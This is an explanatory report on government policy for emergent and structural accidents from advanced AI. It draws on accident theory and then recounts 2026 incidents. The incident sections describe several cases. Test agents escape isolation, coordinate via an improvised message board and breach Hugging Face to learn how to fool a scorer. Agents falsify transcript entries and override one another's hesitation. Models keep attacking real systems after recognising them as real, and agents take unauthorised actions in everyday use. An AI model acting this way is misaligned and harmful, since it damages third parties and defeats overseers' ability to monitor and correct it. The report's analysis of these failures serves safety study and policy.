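# Government policy for preventing accidents from emergent and structural risks of advanced AI

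## What are emergent and structural accidents, and why would a government act on them?

Some accidents with artificial intelligence (AI) come from emergent or structural risks rather than from a single faulty part or anyone's intent to harm. Emergent risk is the chance of harm from behaviour that appears only when parts of a system interact, as when two trading programs each follow their rules and together crash a market. Structural risk is the chance of harm from the incentives and relations among firms or states, even if no one makes a mistake. For example, two firms might each skip a month of testing because the other might release first.

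Both risks matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because developers cannot foresee every setting in which people will use them. Companies also run these models as agents, which act on their own to complete a task, for example by running code or using websites. Large numbers of agents can affect one another, other companies' software and the public. The most extreme risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. Governments can respond with testing, investigations, limits on how failures spread, liability law or agreements with rivals. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on what one thinks causes the accidents.

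### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, writers on AI risk usually divided harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, as with fake videos made for political disruption. An accident meant a system behaving in an unintended way, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that analysts who rely on this division look only at the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the tool or the machine misbehaves. They therefore mostly propose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines, punishments and more careful engineers. The paper proposed adding a structural perspective, which also considers the environment and incentives around the people involved.

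Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the level of risk would have stayed about the same if one person had acted differently, for example if one engineer had been more cautious or one malicious user had lost access. If so, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may help more to know why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, as they acknowledge, so the case is better as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

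AI can change the situation that states and firms are in. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Better data collection and processing might let a rival track missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A state that feared losing them would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive, and any war that followed might involve no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They see a similar pressure in cyber operations, where states would have more reason to break into each other's networks first if AI helped attackers more than defenders.

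The situation developers work in also changes how they build AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off under pressures that better sensors would not have removed. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

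States face the same problem. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Within a country, a legislature or agency with enough staff and competence can impose rules on all competitors at once, but there is no higher authority to do this for states.

Readers have since treated "structural" as a third category alongside the other two, which causes confusion. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues for treating it as a way of looking at any risk. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident that also had structural causes. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The post recommends asking instead how far a change in incentives would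 reduce a particular risk compared with other measures, a question that a government with a limited budget has to answer.

### Complexity, coupling and the limits of testing

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the main theory of emergent accidents after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He used the term "normal accident" for an accident that people should expect in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Such accidents are normal in the sense that they are inherent in the system, but they may be very rare.

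Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes the two conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Subsystems share connections, feedback loops run between them, and instruments give only indirect information. Tight coupling means that there is little time or slack to stop a failure in one part from reaching the next. Steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and there are few substitutes.

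This kind of accident requires a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties. At Three Mile Island, four things failed. Three of these failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any of them separately, but together they produced readings that were correct and yet misleading. The operators followed their training and made matters worse. Over half of the core melted, and according to Perrow, the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saved the rest.

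Tests of individual parts cannot rule out such events, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents have 45 pairs and 120 possible groups of three, and a team could examine the pairs one by one. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages around the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. That many agents have 719,400 pairs and more than 287 million groups of three, even before considering the order and timing of their actions. Most of these combinations will be harmless, and many will be alike where the agents are copies of one model. The figures therefore measure how much testers must leave unexamined, not how many accidents will follow.

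*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to how developers evaluate AI. Benchmark scores, robustness checks and tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers want) measure properties of individual components. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so good scores are necessary but do not establish that the whole system of models, other software, staff and procedures is safe.

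This is a problem for regulators because many AI rules sort systems into risk classes. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that a model rated low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes inside a longer chain of decisions, and that firms will split or rebrand products to stay below a threshold. Paz concludes that no refinement of the classes can fix the approach. That seems too strong, because a regulator could classify whole arrangements instead of single models. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) takes a step in that direction with a graphical notation for how agents, conventional software and people connect. The notation assumes that similar structures produce similar emergent effects, and a regulator would want evidence for that before relying on the notation.

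How well Perrow's theory fits AI remains an open question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly warns that anyone applying it to a particular deployment must describe the interactions involved. Calling AI "complex and tightly coupled" in general proves little. Perrow drew a similar lesson from the year 2000, when people feared that date errors in computers would set off failures around the world. Many systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated, partly because of extensive repairs beforehand and partly because the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. Perrow concluded that the theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, better than the looser connections between them. By that reasoning, the theory should fit a thousand agents that share one model, one network and one set of permissions better than it fits the same number spread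 across unconnected companies.

### Can careful organisations escape?

A rival school, high-reliability theory, studies organisations that run dangerous systems for years without major accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. As Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, these organisations put safety first, design their procedures carefully, keep backups, train constantly (often in simulations) and allow only limited trial and error. Their staff expect trouble and watch for it.

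The two schools disagree most sharply over who should decide in an emergency. Perrow argued that tight coupling calls for central command, because events move fast and only the people at the top see the state of the whole system. But he thought complexity calls for decentralised decisions, because only the people closest to the machinery can make sense of an unexpected interaction, and that an organisation could hardly do both. High-reliability theorists answer that some organisations do both by centralising goals and culture while leaving decisions to people on the spot.

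The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) in the US nuclear weapons system. He found high-reliability theory inadequate, and later argued that backups and safety devices can do more harm than good. Perrow reports this verdict in the encyclopedia article, and he was a party to the dispute.

Williams and Yampolskiy prefer to reconcile the two theories by applying them to different stages of an organisation's life. High-reliability theory describes the early stage, when the organisation has sound procedures, skilled staff and a good record. That record makes people complacent, and they gradually depart from the written rules by taking convenient shortcuts. Perrow's theory describes what happens when an emergency then demands close coordination that the staff can no longer provide.

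The two theories lead to different government policies. Perrow's remedies change the system: make it simpler, loosen the links between its parts, shrink it, or abandon it where the possible catastrophe is too large. In AI this would mean limiting what agents can reach and how fast they can act, and ruling out some connections entirely. High-reliability theory focuses on the organisation, and recommends training, drills and outside checks on whether its professed culture is real. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) follows the second approach, proposing that auditors rate a developer's safety culture on a scale from "pathological", with blame and denial, to one whose members actively look for hidden flaws. A regulator can pursue both approaches for a while, but they conflict when a well-run developer asks to connect a very capable system to a power grid. A high-reliability theorist would see the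 developer's culture as a strong argument for allowing the connection, while Perrow would consider it a weak one.

There is also reason to doubt that AI developers are high-reliability organisations yet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) builds on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Vaughan used "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to accept a breach of safety norms because it has not yet caused harm. Shuttle engineers had documented erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable, until those who urged caution had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The managers who approved it were experienced and believed they were making the right decision.

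Barkett and colleagues find the same mechanisms in the companies that build frontier models. Commercial rivalry makes safety work look like an obstacle, and the companies take a release without incident as evidence that the next one will be safe. Warnings from safety teams get stuck before they reach management. The companies also define, run and enforce most of the tests meant to restrain them. No frontier developer is much more than a decade old, whereas NASA had mature procedures even as it drifted, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 before the two 737 MAX crashes.

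The evidence for this comes from three disasters, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, which Barkett and colleagues chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They concede that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Perrow similarly complains that nobody examines the plants that had the same faults but no accident. The study therefore doesn't give a probability that an AI developer will fail, but it does give regulators good reason not to accept an accident-free record as proof of safety.

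### The dispute over the word "accident"

"Accident" may be too kind a word when people inside an organisation knew of the danger. The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the word absolves developers who should have known better, and that good intentions are no excuse. Krueger thinks "misuse" fits no better, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Instead, in this view, most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger's worry has some basis in how writers use "accident". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, defines accidents as unintentional failures by developers who have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices, which leaves careless developers without a category.

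Several readers replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone. John Wentworth associates industrial "accidents" with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" is the term that sounds as if no one did wrong. Erich Grunewald added that in aviation an accident is roughly any unplanned and undesired loss. Steven Byrnes noted that a presidential commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep some word for harm that developers did not want, since newcomers to the subject tend to assume that the danger comes from people who mean harm. Olivier Coutu sided with Krueger, observing that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident".

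Krueger granted that Shah had a point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less cautious. Byrnes in turn agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy. Much of the disagreement was about what the word "accident" implies, and using it as aviation does resolves most of it, because that sense leaves the question of blame open.

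A commenter on the *Clarifications* post describes a legal scale that runs from intent, through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of a side effect) and negligence (a risk the person should have known about), to pure accident, which no one could have expected the person to foresee. Krueger's claim still has substance, though, because it amounts to saying that most AI disasters would fall in the middle of this scale. The history of industrial disasters gives this some support. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew of the hazards before Chernobyl, Bhopal, *Challenger* and other catastrophes but failed to act. Even Perrow classes those three as avoidable results of large mistakes, and considers true normal accidents far rarer than ordinary component failures. He and Kroll and colleagues disagree about Three Mile Island, which the latter count among the foreseeable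 disasters.

A government needs to know which kind of accident it faces because penalties can deter recklessness and negligence but do little to prevent accidents in which everyone behaved reasonably. For those, the government can only redesign the system or limit the damage.

### Why developers left alone spend too little on safety

Krueger expects firms to neglect the harm they do to outsiders, and considers this the default for any technology with such effects unless regulation intervenes. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Suppose that a precaution costs $5 million and removes a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss. On average it prevents $10 million of damage, so society comes out $5 million ahead. But if the firm would bear only a fifth of the loss, or $200 million, the precaution saves it only $2 million on average, and skipping it is the rational financial choice.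 The firm would have a financial reason to buy the precaution only if it had to bear more than half of the loss.

Competition widens the gap. If the precaution also delays a release and $3 million of profit goes to a competitor, the firm's cost rises to $8 million, although society loses nothing by the transfer. The precaution then pays off for the firm only if the firm would bear more than four-fifths of the loss. If every firm reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because it fears that the others will. Researchers have built formal models of such races. A rule that delays all firms equally removes the $3 million penalty for being the first to take the precaution.

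Perrow calls pushing losses onto the public the "socialisation of risk", and it can happen indirectly. In one of Perrow's cases, a large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well. It hired more traders and employed fewer property inspectors, and the remaining inspectors signed up risky properties to bring in more premiums. The trading profits more than covered the extra claims, but the public bore the additional fires and explosions.

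Companies also have trouble learning about emergent risks. When one company's agents interact with another's, neither company sees the whole interaction, and a company that pays to study it shares the benefit with everyone else. Responsibility may also be spread across developers, operators, regulators and users. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that dividing responsibility can support good checks when roles and powers to intervene are clear, but becomes a weakness when nobody is responsible for some consequential activity.

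Advocates sometimes overstate this argument. It gives a reason to expect firms to spend too little on safety, but it does not show which government measure would correct this at an acceptable cost. The example assumes the 1 percent and the $1 billion, and no regulator has such figures for a frontier model. A precaution that cost $5 million and prevented only $1 million of expected damage would be a waste, however little of the loss the firm bore. Paz also expects firms to evade rules by optimising for the paperwork and moving harm to places where monitoring is weaker. Firms do have some reason of their own to be careful, since customers may leave after a disaster.

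### An early list of government measures

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was one of the first attempts to say what governments could do about such accidents. It sorted failures into three types. In a failure of robustness, unusual inputs make a system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer intended. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. This last type comes closest to loss of control, and the brief already mentioned that a system might resist control, either by design or through a strategy it had learned in training.

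All three types describe one system going wrong, but Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios often also depend on what people do and what happens around the system. In one, which resembles the accidents Perrow described, a chemical plant uses a learned model to judge when it is safe to open the exhaust vents. A windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the model's output remains "safe", and the operators, who have come to trust it, leave the vents open. Elsewhere in the plant, managers start an unscheduled production run for an urgent customer, and chlorine gas drifts towards the city.

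Arnold and Toner list conditions that make severe accidents more likely. Two of these, opaque connections between components and operation too fast for human intervention, correspond closely to complexity and tight coupling. Another, competitive pressure, is a structural cause. They also list untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places at once, so that a single flaw appears in all of them.

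They thought that better technology and consumer pressure would help but were unlikely to be enough, and proposed four federal actions. The government should collect and share reports of accidents and near misses, keeping commercial secrets confidential and perhaps requiring companies to disclose some incidents. It should fund safety research, which then received almost none of the billions spent on AI. It should develop standards and a national testbed, a shared platform on which developers and agencies could stress-test AI systems. It should also work with other countries, possibly including China, which faces the same accident risks.

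The first three measures mainly produce knowledge, which would help most with failures that repeat, such as a sensor fault that has already caused errors at one plant, and less with a combination nobody has seen. None of the four would by itself loosen the coupling between systems or make a developer bear more of the losses it causes. Arnold and Toner presented them as the start of a policy agenda. They wrote that companies had at the time deployed AI mostly in lower-stakes settings, such as ranking newsfeeds and targeting advertisements.

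## Have such accidents happened?

Arnold and Toner had to illustrate their 2021 brief with invented accidents, but by the end of 2026 there were real ones, and at least one was clearly emergent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, although nobody had told them to. Interacting software had caused trouble before, as in the US stock market crash of May 2010, but these agents divided up the work and gave one another orders.

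In most of the other known cases, a single model went beyond its task, often after people set up a test badly. There is much less evidence that commercial or military pressure caused an AI accident.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure their maximum capability. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

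Many of the tasks were practically impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any OpenAI model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw, which the benchmark's designers had not realised. This figure may be higher than OpenAI's because a model can sometimes get the flag by another route. Agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. Some had budgets large enough to run for days, and they searched more and more widely for ways to cheat. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93 percent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

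The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On May 8 OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that required files from the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried to break into an internal software service instead, and failed. On May 12 another agent used that service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

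Responders traced a security alert on June 27 to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic caused the service to fail. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The repair therefore removed the board but left the behaviour in place, which had become more common as training went on.

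On July 8 the agents got around their isolation again and set up a new board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, and by July 13 the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the rest information. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with a very long run.

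The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer that they expected to check their work. They had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

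Messages from other agents also changed what individual agents did. One agent had paused before running unauthorised code because it reasoned that this would harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A test of one agent alone might well have shown the hesitation but missed the effect of other agents' messages.

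The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from July 11 to July 13. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers, gained full control of at least one machine, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used it as a base. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts 17,613 actions by adding the daily totals in Hugging Face's report.

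Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its part in the attack, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert went off at OpenAI, but only because agents were also breaking into the company's own research systems, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, realized it was involved and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

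Eight days passed between the start of the intrusion and the alert. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the version in use in late August, after OpenAI had learned from the incident.

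In several ways this looks like one of Perrow's normal accidents. A shared service connected agents that their operators believed to be separate, and several modest failures combined into a much larger one. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But staff had seen the messages in May and again in June, so the company had more warning than the operators at Three Mile Island. The behaviour was emergent, but the failure to stop it was mostly a familiar failure to pass on and act on warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises. The on-call staff's decision to let the test continue on June 27 resembles the normalisation of deviance that Barkett and colleagues describe, although a single decision is weak evidence of a habit.

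### What the outside investigators could examine

Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from three outsiders. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated from this that they had data on slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

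Few outsiders have had such access to a developer's records. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They received the fuller set for the third visit and revised their report substantially.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. This excluded the warnings in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether the planned repairs would be enough. METR had earlier proposed a broader investigation. A regulator would probably care more about these omitted questions than about how the agents organised themselves, and the public must rely on OpenAI's own statements for most of the answers.

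OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they knew a difficult investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

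No team could read all the material in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The agents had also developed ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although every case the investigators found was a small test. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly solid because a simple search of the records produces nearly the same number, but the account of the agents' motives depends much more on the model's reading of the transcripts.

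OpenAI's own report omits the exact prompt that researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, but readers cannot check whether the wording contributed to the attack.

### Accidents involving a single model

Agents had been exceeding their instructions on a smaller scale for some time. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases as of June 2026 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR graded each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception. It found elements of both in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its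 logs. METR therefore concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case, but by July 2026 agents at OpenAI were falsifying parts of their transcripts.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

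In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because Irregular had invented a target company that shared its name with a real website. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real in all four runs, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the passwords it collected there to go further into that company's systems. Claude had noted early in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that the internet was not real. In the third incident, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into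 one company's application, then stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, since only the most recent of the three stopped. Three uncontrolled cases are far too few to establish this. The company also argued in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This description fits the missing isolation, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

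Meta had a similar accident. Reuters (2026) reported that one of Meta's models hacked another company during testing, after a configuration error by the contractor Irregular gave the model unintended internet access. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, treats the case as one of a series of incidents involving rogue agents. The shared contractor may matter more to a government, because two competing developers depended on Irregular and weaknesses in its test environments could affect both. Arnold and Toner had warned of a similar risk from using one model in many places.

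The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also made mistakes. In its tests, it deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, some agents then exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Some prompts contained errors, and the institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the tests as they ran. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in these tests.

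An OpenAI agent breached government systems behind a public Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. The government said that no personal information was involved, and OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers. The date is uncertain, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives July 18, while Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* gives June.

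Counting from either date, OpenAI took more than seven weeks to tell the government. It did so on September 10 by emailing a department's general address. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. The government announced an inquiry into why they had missed it and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. It was also checking whether the agent had entered three other official websites.

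Accidents also happen in everyday use, usually with much smaller consequences. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo the change (ASD, 2026). The harm was trivial, but the person harmed had not chosen to use the assistant.

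### Pressure and reliance on AI

In some accidents, the people around the system mattered at least as much as the model. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes a case from March 2026. A Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer to a company forum without permission. Only after another employee trusted the answer and followed its advice was sensitive company and user data exposed, for nearly two hours, to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Meta said it found no evidence of misuse.

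The most serious and most disputed case of possible over-reliance on AI is a strike on a school in Iran. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

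*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If the officials are right, Minab was an accident in which the pace of war left people too little time to question the information they had. But outdated intelligence has led to mistaken strikes without any AI. Nobody outside the military can yet tell whether the system made the error more likely, passed it on or had nothing to do with it.

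None of the 2026 test incidents has a documented structural cause either. Neither published investigation examined whether competition led OpenAI to resume testing on July 7, a day or two after it found an intruder's account in its systems. The 2018 Uber crash remains a better documented case of commercial pressure, because investigators established why engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The lack of newer examples may be due more to the questions investigators asked than to the rarity of such pressure.

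### How common and how serious are they?

The known cases do not give a reliable accident rate. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but those were tests in which the model had instructions to attack something and lacked its usual safeguards. Ordinary use should be safer per run. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction in Anthropic's rate would mean one incident in about 2.35 million runs, or roughly 425 in a billion. This is only an illustration, since it combines results from two companies' quite different tests, but even a very low rate can produce many accidents when people use a system often enough.

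The number of known cases is a minimum, because victims often notice nothing. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had detected the activity. Developers also miss cases. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first search overlooked a batch of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The company found the batch in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

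Most of the evidence also comes from the companies whose systems caused the accidents. A developer that never searches its records will have nothing to disclose, so the most open companies can look the most dangerous. Of METR's 44 cases, 21 came from documents Anthropic published about its own models. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, which METR chose as the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

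Companies also decide how much detail to release. In a letter, the office of US Representative Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had refused to give lawmakers information they requested about its incidents. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR that will last at least eight weeks. Anthropic says the terms include access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information. These terms would give METR considerably more access than it had at OpenAI.

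Companies don't filter users' reports, but the number of reports can rise without a rise in incidents. AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users' control, research finds* summarises figures from the Loss of Control Observatory, which monitors posts on X and counted more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. Some of the rise may be real, but the Hugging Face attack was in the news that month, and people who have just read about rogue agents are more likely to notice and post about a misbehaving one.

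The evidence on severity is a little better. Leaving Minab aside, none of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, and the main harms were stolen passwords, exposed data and the cost of repairs. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, placed recent incidents at Level 2 on a scale of loss of control that runs from 0 to 4. The Hugging Face attack could easily have been worse, since the agents had extensive control over another company's systems and used it to look for clues about a test. Their activity dropped sharply on July 12, before Hugging Face cut off access and a week before OpenAI noticed anything. Many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the investigators do not know why.

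## Can a government check AI systems before they are used?

Governments have so far checked AI systems mostly at release. A check at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. In the United States, Congress has passed no law requiring anyone to test a frontier model at any stage. Existing and proposed measures range from voluntary promises to a bill that would let the commerce secretary halt a model's development.

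### Voluntary promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official name for all AI) is a one-page agreement from September 29, 2026. Business Standard describes its four layers of control. The developer monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the developer fixes any problems.

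Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed President Trump's "super intelligence" Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The Accord names no common auditor or test method, so each company chooses its own. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

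CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced on December 3 for putting the Accord into practice. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and they aim to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor hired on time could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against.

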